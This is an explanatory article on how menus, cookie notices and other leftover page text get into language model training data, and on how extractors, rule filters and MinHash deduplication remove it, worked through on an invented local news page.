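# Leftover web page text in language model training data and its effects

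## How a web page becomes training text, and what is left over

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text, most of which comes from web pages. On a web page, menus, cookie notices, share buttons and links to other stories surround the article. The programs that turn pages into plain text do not remove all of this material, so some of it can end up in the training data. Such leftover text, which the page's author did not write, is called *residue*. Residue that repeats from page to page, such as a menu, is called *boilerplate*.

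Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. A training program cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words ("bridge" is usually one token, while an unusual surname may be two or three). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so it corrects the model in the same way for failing to predict "Accept all" on a cookie banner as for failing to predict the end of a sentence about a bridge.

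Recent models with downloadable weights train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), and few sources other than the web have that much text. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that offers a free archive of more than 300 billion captured pages. Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of a 5.93-trillion-token mix in *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model and its data in unusual detail. The share was about 60% for GPT-3, according to *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026), which adds that the largest companies seem to have moved on to their own crawlers. The public evidence about leftover page text therefore comes mostly from open pipelines, and it is hard to tell how well it applies to closed ones.

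### An invented page

The page below is a made-up story from a fictional local newspaper. The numbered lines are what a plain text dump of the page would contain. An *extractor* is a program that turns a page's HTML (the code a browser reads) into plain text and tries to keep only the main content. The last column shows whether an ideal extractor would keep each line.

| Line | Text in the plain dump | Ideal extractor |
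|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harrow Valley Courier · Home · News · Sport · Weather · Sign in | drop |
| 2 | We use cookies to improve your visit. Accept all · Manage settings | drop |
| 3 | Please enable JavaScript to see all of this page. | drop |
| 4 | Mill bridge to close for six weeks | keep |
| 5 | By Dana Whitlock, 12 March, 3 min read | disputed |
| 6 | The mill bridge in February. Photo: T. Oakes / Courier | disputed |
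| 7 | The stone bridge over the Lenn will close on Monday while engineers replace two cracked supports, the county council said. | keep |
| 8 | Drivers will have to take the ring road, which adds about four miles to the trip into town. | keep |
| 9 | Harrow Buses @harrowbuses: The 14 will stop at the church until May. 12 replies 48 reposts 203 likes | disputed |
| 10 | The council hopes to reopen the bridge by 1 May, though work on the footpath will go on into June. | keep |
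| 11 | Share this story: Email · Copy link · 57 shares | drop |
| 12 | 2 comments. millrat: They said six weeks last time too. | disputed |
| 13 | Read more: Residents reject the townâ€™s plan for a flood wall, saying the drawings... | drop |
| 14 | img_7f3a9c1e04_640x360 | drop |
| 15 | © Harrow Valley Courier. Terms · Privacy · Contact | drop |

The headline and the three paragraphs make up 65 of the dump's 168 words. Because the page is short, this share is lower than it would be for a long essay.

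### From crawl to training

A *crawler* is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Common Crawl ran its latest crawl between 6 and 19 November 2026 and captured 2.20 billion pages (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawler cuts off any page longer than 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so a longer page loses its end before any cleaning starts. Some pages never enter the archive, and no later filter can recover them. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) sets out to measure this limit.

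Common Crawl publishes each capture in several formats, including WARC and WET. A WARC file holds the server's raw response, including the HTML. A WET file holds only the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from that response. The November crawl takes up 87.78 TiB as compressed WARC files and 6.03 TiB as WET files, so the WET version is a much smaller download, and it needs no extractor. Its text is also close to the plain dump above. The sample WET record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* comes from Wikipedia's article on Saturn, and after the title it contains twenty lines of menu text ("Jump to content", "Random article", "Donate") and none of the article's text.

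Early corpora such as C4 and RedPajama used WET files (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Extractor*). Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found too many menus and advertisements in the WET files, so they extracted text from the WARC files with trafilatura instead. Most large open corpora since then have also started from WARC files, but they use different extractors.

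Next come filters, which must use little compute at this scale. The usual tools are hand-written rules and small classifiers (Liang, 2026, *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*). The *Olmo 3* pipeline started from 252.6 billion documents. It dropped spam and adult sites by web address, then pages that were too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive, and then everything a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion. The bridge story would probably pass because it is an ordinary page in English, and most of these rules would leave its residue in place. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) criticises rule filters in general because each rule mostly keeps or drops a whole page, while the noise is in particular lines.

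For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues did filter individual lines. They deleted lines that contained only a counter ("3 likes"), only digits, a single word or mostly capitals, and they trimmed phrases such as "sign-in" and "Read more..." from lines of ten words or fewer. If the flagged lines held more than 5% of a document's words, they removed the whole document. On a page as short as the invented one, nine flagged words would be enough to remove the bridge story too.

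*Deduplication* means removing repeated pages, passages or lines, whether the copies are exact or near-exact. The *Olmo 3* pipeline did it in three passes. Removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. The last pass searched inside documents for repeated strings of 500 bytes or more and kept at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

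Near-copies are the harder case, because nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair. The standard shortcut is MinHash. In the version that Penedo and colleagues used, a program lists every run of five tokens in a document and boils the list down to 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents count as duplicates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction $s$ of their five-token runs, the chance of that is

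$$P = 1-(1-s^{20})^{450}.$$

The chance is 99.4% for $s = 0.8$, 76% for $s = 0.75$, and about 0.04% for $s = 0.5$, so the method catches pages that are almost entirely the same. If two stories from one newspaper share a menu, a cookie notice and a footer but have different paragraphs, both will nearly always be kept, along with the shared text. The 500-byte pass would not help with the invented page either, since its first three lines total fewer than 200 bytes.

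A *quality classifier* is a small model that scores each document, so that a pipeline can favour the highest-scoring ones. *Olmo 3* describes one trained to distinguish question-and-answer and chat data from ordinary web text. The developers then sorted the pool into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each and drew more heavily on the better tiers. Many pipelines also check for *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data. Held describes a check that removes any document sharing an exact run of 13 words with a test.

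About 3.15 billion Common Crawl documents, roughly one in eighty of the starting set, contributed at least one token to the *Olmo 3* training mix.

### How researchers score a cleaning method

The usual test of a pipeline is to train a model on its output and see how the model does. One measure is *perplexity*, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

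$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\right),$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Lower means the text was easier to predict. (Boilerplate is very easy to predict once a model has met it often, so a low perplexity is not always a compliment to the text.) Some papers report *bits per byte*, which divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes, so that models with different tokens can be compared.

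The other measure is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Many papers on web data report the Core score from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project that compares ways of cleaning the same pool of Common Crawl pages. The score is an average over 22 tasks, each scaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For example, a model that gets 40% right on four-choice questions scores 0.2, because it beats the 25% expected from guessing by 15 points out of a possible 75.

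### Kinds of residue

Navigation and notices (lines 1, 2, 3 and 15) come from the frame that a site puts around every page. In tidy HTML, the menu sits in a `<nav>` or `<header>` element and the footer in a `<footer>`, so an extractor can drop them. Cookie banners are harder to remove because many sites put them in a `<div>`, a general-purpose container that also holds articles. Line 3 typically comes from a `<noscript>` element, which is in the HTML even though browsers display it only when scripts are off, so few readers see it. Sometimes an extractor finds almost nothing on a page except such a notice. The eight largest groups of near-duplicates that Penedo and colleagues found included one for a notice to enable JavaScript and one for a cookie notice, each with hundreds of thousands of documents.

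Scripts and style rules are code for the browser and belong in `<script>` and `<style>` elements. The extraction pipeline in Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *AICC*, deletes both elements first. Remnants get through when code is in the wrong place, for instance when a plugin prints its settings into the body of the page or a closing tag is missing. The invented page contains no such remnants.

Line 9 is an embedded social media post. Sites often include such a post in the HTML as a `<blockquote>` containing its text and its author's handle, which a script from the platform later formats as a box. An extractor that doesn't run scripts gets only the unformatted text and handle. The share buttons and the count in line 11 have a similar origin, but they don't come with any useful sentences.

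The site's publishing software creates teasers such as line 13 by cutting the summary of another article after a set number of characters and adding dots. The text is prose written by a person, but it is about that other article and stops mid-sentence.

Sometimes a whole page is residue because nearly all of its text comes from a *template*, a fixed pattern in which only a few slots change from page to page. Two more of the large RefinedWeb groups were a notice for disabled customers that differed only in its phone numbers and a "domain name for sale" page. Layout templates are even more common. Ma and colleagues sorted about 300 billion Common Crawl pages into about 1.2 billion groups by HTML structure, an average of 250 pages per group. Pages with the same HTML structure may have no sentences in common, so the figure does not measure repeated text. But it suggests why residue appears in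 large amounts, since an extractor that misses the cookie banner on one page of a site will probably miss it on all the others.

Hash strings like line 14 are identifiers that software generates for image files, sessions and stored copies. They look random and mean nothing to a reader. Decoding errors damage real text. The odd characters in "townâ€™s" appear when one program stores a curly apostrophe as three bytes under the UTF-8 standard and another reads each byte as a separate character under an older standard.

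### Disputed cases

Authorship alone does not always determine which text an extractor should keep. Readers, rather than the article's author, write the comments below an article, but a forum page consists almost entirely of comments. Li and colleagues describe trafilatura as built to capture comments, lists and tables, while jusText, an older extractor that looks for full English sentences, generally removes tables. A page of election results loses nearly all its content when its tables are removed. But many sites use tables only for layout, and Ma and colleagues needed special rules to tell the two uses apart.

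Half of the caption in line 6 describes the bridge, and the rest is a credit in a fixed format. Headings are short and often lack a verb, so they look like menu items. A rule that removes one-word lines in capitals deletes "INGREDIENTS" from a recipe as well as "HOME" from a menu. In line 9, a reader who takes the bus would want the sentence about the church but wouldn't need the 203 likes. Two careful people would probably label the invented page differently, so any measurement of how much residue a corpus contains depends partly on who labels the text.

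Researchers also disagree about what to do with residue. Penedo and colleagues favour strict removal, even if it discards some good pages, because they think the web has text to spare. Li and colleagues would keep more by combining several extractors and protecting tables and code, because a single extractor loses usable text. Yu and colleagues, like Liang, use a language model that can cut or rewrite parts of each page, so that one noisy paragraph doesn't determine whether the rest is kept. Others would deliberately keep some residue, such as markup or the page's web address, because they think a model can use it to learn what kind of text the page contains.

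## How extractors tell main text from the rest

On most web pages, the main text comes in long blocks of ordinary sentences with few links, while menus, notices and teasers come in short blocks with many links. Nearly every extractor relies on this difference. Older extractors use rules about length and links, and newer ones use models trained on labelled pages.

### jusText

jusText, first released in 2011, is simple enough to run by hand on the bridge story. It cuts a page into blocks at every tag that normally starts a new line on screen, such as a paragraph, a heading, a list item or a table cell. It then measures each block's length in characters, its *link density* (the share of those characters inside links) and its *stopword density*. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "to" and "will". Sentences are full of them and menus mostly lack them. (The first release measured length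 in words. According to the changelog on PyPI, the index of Python software, characters replaced words within months, because words are hard to count in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.)

The default thresholds below come from Docs.rs' *justext 0.1.0*, the documentation of a Rust version that keeps the Python original's settings. jusText goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

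1. If link density is above 0.2, the block is bad.
2. If the block is shorter than 70 characters, it is bad if it contains a link and "short" (undecided) if it doesn't.
3. If stopword density is at least 0.32, the block is good if it is longer than 200 characters and near-good otherwise.
4. If stopword density is at least 0.30, the block is near-good.
5. Any other block is bad.

The menu in line 1 of the bridge story has 63 characters. If all six items are links, 48 of those characters are link text, so the link density is 0.76 and the block is bad. Line 7, the first paragraph, has 122 characters and no links. Even on a strict count, 7 of its 20 words are stopwords ("the" three times, "over", "will", "on" and "while"), so its stopword density is 0.35. That is enough for rule 3, but the paragraph is too short to be good, so it is near-good.

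Short and near-good blocks then get a final class from their neighbours. The original Python code, which a user quoted on Polar, a site for funding open-source work, shows how:

- A short heading becomes near-good if a good block follows within about 200 characters.
- A short block between two good blocks becomes good, and one between two bad blocks becomes bad. Between one of each, it becomes good only if there is a near-good block on the bad side, closer than the bad one.
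- A near-good block becomes good unless the nearest good or bad block on each side is bad.
- Some headings that lost out in the earlier steps get another chance if a good block follows closely.

jusText would return an empty document for the bridge story. No line is longer than 200 characters, so no block starts out good, and no block can become good later unless the page already has one.

Without the paragraph break between lines 7 and 8, the combined block would have 214 characters and a stopword density of 0.42, so jusText would classify it as good. It would then also keep the headline, which is close enough to that block, and the byline and caption in between, as long as they contain no links. But it might still drop the last paragraph, line 10. If the bus company's name and handle in line 9 are a link, they make up 25 of that block's 100 characters, which makes the block bad. Line 10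 is then a near-good block between a bad block and the share links, so jusText drops it.

Some of this strictness is intended. Sketch Engine, a program linguists use to build and search text collections, uses jusText. Sketch Engine's *How to build a linguistically valuable corpus from the web* shows a news home page from which no text is kept, because no piece of text on it is long enough to be worth studying.

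### Boilerpipe

Boilerpipe (2010) uses similar clues, but its developers used machine learning to set the thresholds. They computed 67 features for each labelled block in 621 news articles. All were "shallow" features, such as word counts and the share of capital letters, which can be measured without understanding the text. They then used these features to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. After pruning, the tree used only the number of words and the link density, each measured for the block and the blocks just before and after it.

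A block doesn't count as main text if more than a third of its words are in links. Otherwise, it counts if it has more than 16 words, or more than 40 if the previous block was mostly links. A shorter block can still count if the next block is long enough, or if the previous block has more than four words and isn't mostly links.

The three paragraphs of the bridge story have 20, 18 and 20 words, so Boilerpipe keeps all of them. If line 9 is a single block, Boilerpipe keeps it too, including the 203 likes, because only three of its 18 words are in links. A variant for news articles also looks for phrases such as "User comments" to find where the article ends.

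### Trafilatura and resiliparse

A browser reads HTML as a tree of nested elements. Trafilatura, which Barbaresi (2021) introduced as a tool for extracting main text, comments and metadata, works mainly on that tree. Its current code first cleans the tree and removes unwanted branches. It then looks for the main text with XPath rules, which pick out elements by tag, class name and position. For instance, a rule might match any `<div>` whose class name contains "article-body".

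If the rules find too little, trafilatura has fallbacks, including jusText and Readability, Mozilla's reader-view algorithm, which scores branches of the tree by how much text they hold. The fallback code lists elements to strip out, including `<nav>`, `<footer>` and `<noscript>`, which would catch the script warning in line 3 of the bridge story. The list also includes `<figure>`, so the code would catch the caption in line 6 if the site put it in that element. jusText's version can replace another version only if that other version is at most three times as long. According to a comment in the code, when the developers tried higher limits, every additional replacement was a mistake.

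Resiliparse is built for speed. It drops elements from the page's tree based on their tags and on patterns in their class names and identifiers, and it doesn't check its result against a second extractor. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested extractors on pages that each came with phrases from the main text that should be kept and phrases from the boilerplate that should be dropped. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the wanted phrases and 6.6% of the unwanted ones, while resiliparse kept 74.5% and 22.8%. A pipeline that uses resiliparse therefore gets more of the main text than one that uses Trafilatura, but leaves over three times as much boilerplate for later filters.

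### Extractors that learn from labelled pages

NeuScraper, from 2024, converts each piece of text in the page tree into a vector. A small neural network then labels each piece as main text or not, taking the surrounding pieces into account. ReaderLM-v2 is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that reads a page's HTML and writes the main content as Markdown. Because it generates the text, it can repeat passages or add text that wasn't on the page.

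Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed *Dripper* to use a language model's judgement without that risk. The model only labels blocks of the page and writes none of the text itself; ordinary code does the rest. Ma and colleagues, from the same laboratory in Shanghai, call the system MinerU-HTML.

The first problem is length. In a sample of 14,000 Common Crawl files, 29.3% were longer than 32,000 tokens, the most that Dripper's model can read. A program therefore makes a simplified copy of each page. It removes elements such as `<script>`, `<style>`, `<header>` and `<aside>`, along with every attribute except class names and identifiers, which often hint at what an element is for. It then groups the rest into numbered blocks and normally keeps a table or list whole. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the copy also shortens long blocks, for example by keeping only the first 200 characters of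 a paragraph, because that is usually enough to tell what it is. The average page shrinks from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. (Removing `<header>` has a cost, since some sites put the headline there.)

Dripper then uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B, to label each block "main" or "other". The model learned from 986,442 pages that Liu and colleagues chose to cover many layouts. A far larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had labelled those pages, so Dripper's labels largely follow DeepSeek's criteria for main text.

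A language model normally picks each token from its whole vocabulary. Dripper's output has to follow a fixed pattern of block numbers and labels, so a small program rules out every token that would break the pattern. The model chooses only the label for each block, from two possible words. It can still mislabel a block, but it can't invent a sentence or get stuck in a loop. The constraint raised the accuracy score only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878, so its main benefit is that the output is always usable. Finally, a program collects the "main" blocks from a second copy of the page, in which tables and code are still complete.

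Shortening the input saves more than it might seem. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations for $N$ input tokens and $M$ output tokens as

$$4Ld\left(N^2 + MN + \tfrac{1}{2}M^2\right) + 24Ld^2(N+M),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the model (28) and $d$ is the width of each layer (1,024). Because of the $N^2$ term, long pages are disproportionately expensive. Dripper's average input is 15.6% as long as the raw HTML, but the average cost is only 4.4% of what the same model would need to read the raw page and write out its text.

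That still takes a lot of computing time for a whole crawl. Liu and colleagues report 3.08 pages per second on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the 2.20 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl would take about 198,000 GPU-hours. Foley measured 1.57 seconds per page on the same kind of GPU, so the crawl would take close to a million GPU-hours. Without a GPU, Resiliparse took 28 milliseconds per page and trafilatura took 97.

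Ma and colleagues avoid running the model on every page by using groups of pages with the same HTML structure. They run the model on one page from each group, turn its labels into XPath rules and apply those rules to the other pages, which needs no GPU. Only 0.4% of pages go through the model. If the model mislabels the cookie banner on that one page, however, the mistake carries over to the whole group.

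### Scores against human annotation

To score an extractor, researchers compare its output with text that people have marked as the main content. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the extracted text that belongs there, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of the main text that the extractor found. The usual summary is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high.

CleanEval, a 2007 contest, was an early attempt at a common test. Its organisers had 23 students clean 684 English pages, one student per page, and scored nine systems by how many words they would have to insert or delete to match the students' versions. Seven of the nine scored between 80.9 and 84.1 out of 100, although their methods were very different. A year later, an older and much simpler method scored 85.4 by keeping only the continuous stretch of the page with the most words and the fewest tags. Part of the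 problem was that every page counted equally. One page contained only the words "404 : Page Not Found", which the student had removed, so a system got 0 for that page if it kept them and 100 if it dropped them.

Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms*, merged CleanEval with seven other datasets into a collection of 3,985 pages and ran 14 extractors on them. They also ran five plain converters, which turn HTML into text and aren't meant to find the main content. They measured a page's complexity as the share of its text that is not main content, which is about 0.61 for the bridge story. Readability had the highest median score of any single extractor, while Trafilatura had the highest mean, according to its documentation. Combining extractors by majority vote did better still. The neural extractors of the time did rather poorly.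 Resiliparse, from the same research group, finished in the lower half but was about ten times faster than the others.

These rankings depend on what the annotators counted as main text. In *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages*, Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that reader comments made up 48% of the text marked as correct in Dragnet, the largest of the eight datasets, although most extractors skip comments by default. Once they removed the comments, Readability's score rose from 0.806 to 0.896 and trafilatura's from 0.839 to 0.861, which put Readability ahead. Scores also vary by language. On news pages, trafilatura scored 0.883 in English and 0.555 in Chinese. Clues such as commas and character counts, tuned on English pages, don't work as well in Chinese.

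Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WebMainBench to evaluate Dripper. It has 7,809 pages from 5,434 domains, and at least two people checked each annotation. Comments count as main text, but usernames and timestamps don't. Extractors are scored by F1 over five-word sequences.

In the table below, the scores on the older datasets and on WebMainBench come from Liu and colleagues. The other scores come from Foley and are based on 1,497 pages of seven types. Foley counted single words in any order, so scores are comparable only within a column.

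| Extractor | Eight older datasets | WebMainBench | Seven page types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.816 | 0.878 | 0.827 |
| trafilatura | 0.783 | 0.640 | 0.791 |
| resiliparse | 0.723 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| jusText | 0.693 | 0.478 | 0.707 |
| Boilerpipe (Python version) | 0.622 | 0.544 | 0.687 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.308 | 0.228 | 0.741 |

Dripper leads all three columns, but its lead over trafilatura is 24 points on its developers' own benchmark and only 3 or 4 points elsewhere. WebMainBench probably exaggerates the gap. It rewards comments, and it compares most tools as Markdown, so lost formatting can cost points as well. A converter that removes nothing at all scored 0.604 there, almost as much as trafilatura. (The scores have also moved between papers. Ma and colleagues gave the same system 0.818 on a slightly larger version of the benchmark.)

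Foley's results by page type show where the model helps. On articles, Dripper and trafilatura score almost the same, at 0.928 and 0.924. On forums, Dripper scores 0.794 and trafilatura 0.575, because many rule-based extractors treat anything labelled as a comment as boilerplate, even though comments are the main content of a forum. Trafilatura leads on software documentation, by 0.888 to 0.838, and neither does well on shop pages that list many products.

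Foley's own tool scored highest on Foley's pages, at 0.859, but Foley had tuned it on those same pages. The tool first identifies a page's type and then applies rules for that type. It also came first on 511 pages that Foley had held out, though those results don't include Dripper. A language model, Claude, drafted the annotations and one person reviewed them, so the benchmark may reflect some of Claude's tendencies in marking where an article ends.

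### How a good score can hide a lost table

Suppose a programming tutorial has 1,000 words of main text, 60 of them in a code example. An extractor that drops the example and gets everything else right has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94, so its F1 is 0.97, even though the tutorial may be useless without the code. If the extractor keeps the code but loses the line breaks and indentation, a score that counts words regardless of order doesn't change, although a Python program won't run that way. Such a score also stays the same when a table comes out as one long string of numbers.

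Rule-based extractors are especially likely to misclassify tables and code as boilerplate. A table cell is a very short block and a line of code has few stopwords, so jusText's first pass will rarely label either one "good".

Ma and colleagues scored code and formulas separately, by how closely each extracted piece matched the original, character by character. Trafilatura scored 0.13 for code blocks and 0.61 for formulas, while their own system scored 0.91 and 0.94. Liu and colleagues give trafilatura 0.60 for the whole text of pages that contain code, so the page score alone would hide most of the damage to the code.

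### What the large corpora use

FineWeb, another large open corpus, uses trafilatura because the WET text contained too much boilerplate, which is much the same reason RefinedWeb uses it. DCLM uses resiliparse. In its tests, models trained on text from either extractor did about equally well, but resiliparse was much faster.

Ma and colleagues used Dripper to build their corpus, AICC, which has 7.3 trillion tokens from two Common Crawl snapshots. They wanted to keep formulas, code and tables intact, but doubted that better rules would do this, since a rule that fixes one kind of page often breaks another. A model-based extractor can improve with more labelled pages or a stronger base model.

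## The case for strict removal by rules, deduplication and classifiers

No extractor removes all the residue, so the builders of a corpus still have to decide how hard to clean its output. Supporters of strict removal would delete whatever looks like residue and accept losing some good text. Their main argument is that residue wastes computation. Training on a token of a cookie notice takes as much computation as training on a token of an article, and nobody wants a model to learn cookie notices. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, each percentage point of residue is 150 billion tokens. Web text is also plentiful. Penedo and colleagues discarded nearly 90% of the documents in Common Crawl to build RefinedWeb and still had about five trillion tokens.

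Removal itself costs little. In *LP Data Pipeline*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) cleaned 4 terabytes of Common Crawl data in 4 hours and 22 minutes on 128 eight-core machines without GPUs, for an estimated $353. The rule-based filters took 25 minutes of that time and cost $27.

### Rules for lines and pages

The best-known rules come from C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from WET files. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced it, describes most of the text in those files as gibberish or boilerplate. The main rules were:

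- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript".
- Delete any line with a policy notice, such as "terms of use" or "cookie policy".
- Delete any page that contains a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.
- Delete any page that contains "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use as a placeholder.
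- Delete any page with fewer than five sentences.
- If the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.

C4's rules, together with a language check and a list of banned words, reduced a month's crawl from around 20 terabytes of text to about 750 gigabytes. The original C4 paper doesn't list the policy rule, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) includes it in its account of C4. FineWeb is a later corpus than RefinedWeb, from a different team with the same first author.

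The punctuation rule makes nearly all the deletions in the bridge story. It removes the menu, the cookie banner, the share links, the image hash and the footer, but also the headline, the byline, the caption and the embedded post about the bus. Line 3 ends in a period, so the "Javascript" rule has to remove it. The three paragraphs and the reader's comment in line 12 survive. The teaser in line 13 survives only if the program counts its three dots as a period. The comment supplies two of the five or six remaining sentences. If the program counts sentences at this stage, the page would fall below the minimum without the comment, and C4 would lose the whole story.

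The rules are imprecise in other ways too. The one that removes script warnings can also remove sentences from JavaScript tutorials, and another discards an entire programming page if it contains a single curly bracket.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a DeepMind model whose web data went through rules that mostly judge whole pages. The pipeline deletes a page in any of these cases:

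- It has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, or its average word length is outside 3 to 10 characters.
- It has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, for every ten words.
- More than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, or more than 30% end in an ellipsis.
- Fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter.
- It contains fewer than two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

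The pipeline also limits repetition within a page. At most 30% of the lines may be duplicates, and duplicate lines may hold at most 20% of the characters. The same two limits apply to paragraphs. The most frequent two-word phrase may make up at most 20% of the characters, the most frequent three-word phrase 18%, and the most frequent four-word phrase 16%. For longer phrases, the limit applies to all duplicates combined. It is 15% for five-word phrases and falls by one point with each extra word, to 10% for ten-word phrases.

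The ellipsis limit catches pages that consist largely of cut-off teasers, such as a news site's front page, but not a single teaser under an article. In the bridge story, one line in fifteen ends in an ellipsis. The page would need six more teasers to cross the 30% limit, and the pipeline would then delete the article along with the teasers. Gopher's developers acknowledge in their datasheet that a lot of redundancy remains within documents, in paragraphs and sentences, and that some of it comes from different instances of the same textual pattern.

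For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Gopher's page rules and added the line rules for counters, digits, capitals and single words, because trafilatura still left menus and counters in the text. In lines of ten words or fewer, they also trim phrases such as "sign-in" at the start, "Read more..." at the end and "items in cart" anywhere. Going by those examples, the rules would catch only the image hash in the plain dump of the bridge story, because that line counts as a single word. They would miss "Sign in" because it comes at the end of the menu, "Read more" because it starts a 14-word teaser, and the 203 likes because they share a line with a sentence about a bus. One flagged word in 168 is well under the 5% cut-off, so the page would stay in the corpus. The rules would work better if the extractor put each counter and link on its own line.

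Versions of these rules are still in use. NVIDIA's *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*, which documents part of a data-cleaning toolkit, includes the bullet and ellipsis limits. It also includes a less strict version of the policy rule, which discards a page only if more than 40% of its paragraphs contain phrases such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy".

### How well the rules did in their own tests

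Each of these teams ran ablations, in which they trained the same model on versions of the data prepared with and without a given step. The models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

Gopher's developers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples. The page rules sharply reduced the loss on test texts that included summaries and passages from books, and deduplication reduced it further. The developers thought these samples understated the benefit of deduplication because small samples contain fewer duplicates.

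In the RefinedWeb experiments, a model with one billion parameters averaged 52.7% over six benchmarks when trained on the extracted text, 54.3% after filtering, and 56.2% after both filtering and deduplication. At three billion parameters, the scores were 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.8%. Penedo and colleagues also applied their filters to four other corpora, which raised the score by 0.4 to 0.8 points on three and lowered it by 0.4 on the fourth. Deduplication raised the score on all four, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. They did not test the line rules separately, explaining that the effect of most single rules may be too small to measure.

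The punctuation rule performed especially well in two later tests. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compared rule sets using 1.2-billion-parameter models. The punctuation rule alone did better than either the full C4 set or the full Gopher set, and combining it with Gopher's rules did best. But the punctuation rule marked far more text for removal, at 22.7% of all characters against 15.2% for all of Gopher's rules together.

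For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested the C4 rules on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the right ending for a short passage. The punctuation rule again gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. All the other C4 rules together gave a slightly larger gain and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses those without the punctuation rule.

The rules aimed most directly at residue are the hardest to judge. The "lorem ipsum", "Javascript" and policy rules each removed less than 0.5% of the tokens, so the FineWeb team did not train separate models to test them. Trafilatura had probably removed most of the notices already. The measured gains come mainly from rules about the form of the text, which also remove spam, keyword lists and fragments of chat. The ablations are therefore good evidence that cleaning web text helps, but much weaker evidence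 about how leftover cookie notices affect a model.

### Matching whole pages

A rule has to anticipate what residue looks like. Deduplication relies only on its repetition, so it works on notices that nobody thought to list. It also saves computation. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, removing duplicates shrank training sets by up to 19%, and the resulting models had perplexity that was no worse and in some cases up to 10% lower. (It reduces memorization as well.)

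The FineWeb team used a version of MinHash that needed less computation than the RefinedWeb team's, with 112 hash functions instead of 9,000. The similarity $s$ of two pages is the number of five-word runs they share divided by the number of different runs across both. A hash function turns each run into a number that is fixed but effectively random, and the program keeps the smallest number from each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of the runs. The two pages have the same minimum only if that run is on both of them, which happens with probability $s$.

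RefinedWeb's match formula follows from this. With $b$ groups, or bands, of $r$ hashes each, a whole band agrees with probability $s^r$, and two pages match unless every band has a disagreement:

$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8, so the chance of a match between two pages with a similarity of 0.75 is $1 - (1 - 0.75^8)^{14}$, or about 77%. It is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The cut-off is less sharp than RefinedWeb's. At a similarity of 0.5, the chance of a match is about 5% for FineWeb and 0.04% for RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues judged the savings in computing and storage to be worth the less sharp cut-off.

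The program then groups matching pages into clusters. If page A matches C and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The program keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster.

Now suppose that another story in the Harrow Valley Courier is as long as the bridge story and has the same menu, cookie notice, script warning, share links and footer. Each page has 164 five-word runs, and 29 of them are on both. The similarity is 29/299, or about 0.10, and the chance of a match is roughly one in nine million. More generally, if a template supplies a fraction $t$ of the runs on each of two equally long pages, and nothing else matches, the similarity is

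$$s = \frac{t}{2-t}.$$

To reach 0.75, the template has to make up about 86% of each page, which a template wrapped around an article rarely does.

A very large template can also make deduplication treat different pages as duplicates. One of the eight largest clusters that Penedo and colleagues found for RefinedWeb came from an online opera shop whose pages had different content but the same large footer. The pipeline keeps only one page per cluster, so it discarded the other pages' content along with their footers.

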